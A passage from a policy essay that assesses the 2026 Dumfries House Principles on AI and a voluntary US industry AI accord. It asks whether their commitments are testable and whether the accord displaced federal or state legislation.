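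The Ditchley Foundation's *Ditchley launches the Dumfries House Principles on AI* (2026) summarises the principles. AI should serve humans and the environment and create opportunities in work and education, and people should share its benefits and burdens fairly. Developers should show "prudence at the frontier", and humans should remain accountable.

As the foundation describes them, none of the principles is testable, because none specifies an act, a threshold or a date. The foundation names participants such as Google DeepMind, Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon, but doesn't list anyone as having promised anything. George Osborne, who runs OpenAI's work with governments, said the company welcomed the principles, which is different from promising to follow them.

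The principle closest to a commitment is that humans should retain responsibility for the most consequential decisions, according to The Straits Times' *King Charles and tech giants set out principles for human-centred AI* (2026). This might mean that a person must approve each such decision, or only that a person must answer for it afterwards. A doctor who signs 300 AI recommendations a day without reading them retains responsibility in the second sense. To make the principle testable, its drafters would have to choose between these meanings and list the decisions it covers.

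It would be unfair to call this a failure, because the foundation states that the aim is "not to prescribe a regulatory system" but to frame values against which people can judge their choices. John Lazar, president of the Royal Academy of Engineering, said it was engineers' job to put the principles into practice by testing and monitoring systems and being clear about who is accountable at each stage. Defenders of the principles of 2016 to 2022 argued similarly that a shared vocabulary has to come before exact promises.

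By December 2026 that case is harder to make. Companies and governments spent most of a decade publishing principles about fairness and human control, and have since moved on to thresholds, deadlines and auditors. Many people agree that AI's benefits should be shared fairly, as they did in 2018. An outsider can learn more from the accord's promise to hire an auditor by 31 December than from all the themes in the foundation's summary, even though the promise leaves out most of the details.

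Confidential drafting also keeps outsiders from seeing how commitments change. The European code went through three published drafts, so readers could see that a promise about outside evaluators had become firmer and narrower. Nobody outside the Dumfries House discussions can tell whether someone proposed a more exact principle and someone else removed it.

### Did the accord hold back a law?

The accord leaves room for legislation, but only in tentative terms: over time, "it may make sense to codify these steps". This is weaker than the White House document of 2023, which described its commitments as a first step towards "binding obligations".

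On the day of the signing, within hours of the president's announcement that companies would police themselves, Senator Ted Cruz blocked a bill by Senator Mark Warner to give outsiders access to AI models before their release. The timing will stand out to anyone who suspects that voluntary codes displace law.

The timing is weak evidence that one caused the other. Trump posted the text of the accord only late that evening, according to Rugaber and colleagues, so public reaction to it probably didn't affect the Senate, although senators may have known that an agreement was coming. More importantly, the obstacles to legislation existed before the accord. Duball describes the accord as a stopgap for federal legislation, which Trump still opposed and over which Congress was already deadlocked. A government that dislikes regulation is likely to favour a voluntary accord and to have allies who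 block bills, without either causing the other.

House Speaker Mike Johnson's presence at Trump's meeting with the executives is more suggestive, because the Speaker has great influence over which bills the House votes on. Johnson told reporters that technological change had "rendered obsolete" the proposals in an earlier House report on AI, and that consensus was "elusive". But he could have given the same reasons without an accord. A lawmaker who dropped their support for Warner's bill and cited the accord would be better evidence of displacement.

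The accord is also a poor substitute for the bill, which would require companies to let an outsider examine a model before release. None of the accord's four layers requires this. The auditor checks whether controls are working, but could do so long after a model goes on sale. If the accord persuaded any senator that the bill was unnecessary, that senator gave up pre-release access.

There is no sign so far that the accord has displaced state laws. New York's and Illinois's laws still take effect at the start of 2027, just after the accord's first deadline. Illinois will require annual independent audits of large developers from 2028, under a law that its governor signed two months before the accord. The companies had therefore promised to do, somewhat earlier and with no penalty for failing, what a state was already going to require. This looks more like a voluntary code based on a law than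 the other way round. The accord could still harm state regulation, because members of Congress have tried before to override state AI rules and could now point to a national agreement that covers some of the same ground.

The December dates are the best evidence that the accord could develop into something firmer. In 65 days it gained deadlines, which the 2023 commitments never did. But on the theory of signing first and specifying later, texts become exact because the parties learn from trying them out, and the companies can't have learned much about audits before hiring the auditors. Pressure more likely produced the dates. In the preceding weeks, voters turned against the AI industry in the midterm elections and California sued OpenAI. This fits the prediction by critics of voluntary codes that companies will offer more when the threat of law grows.

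Pressure that makes a promise more exact is still useful, and lawmakers who want to codify the four steps can now start from some dated commitments. But if they copied the steps as they stand, companies would be legally required to hire an auditor without having to reach any particular level of safety. The law would require little of the six signatories beyond what they had already agreed to do.
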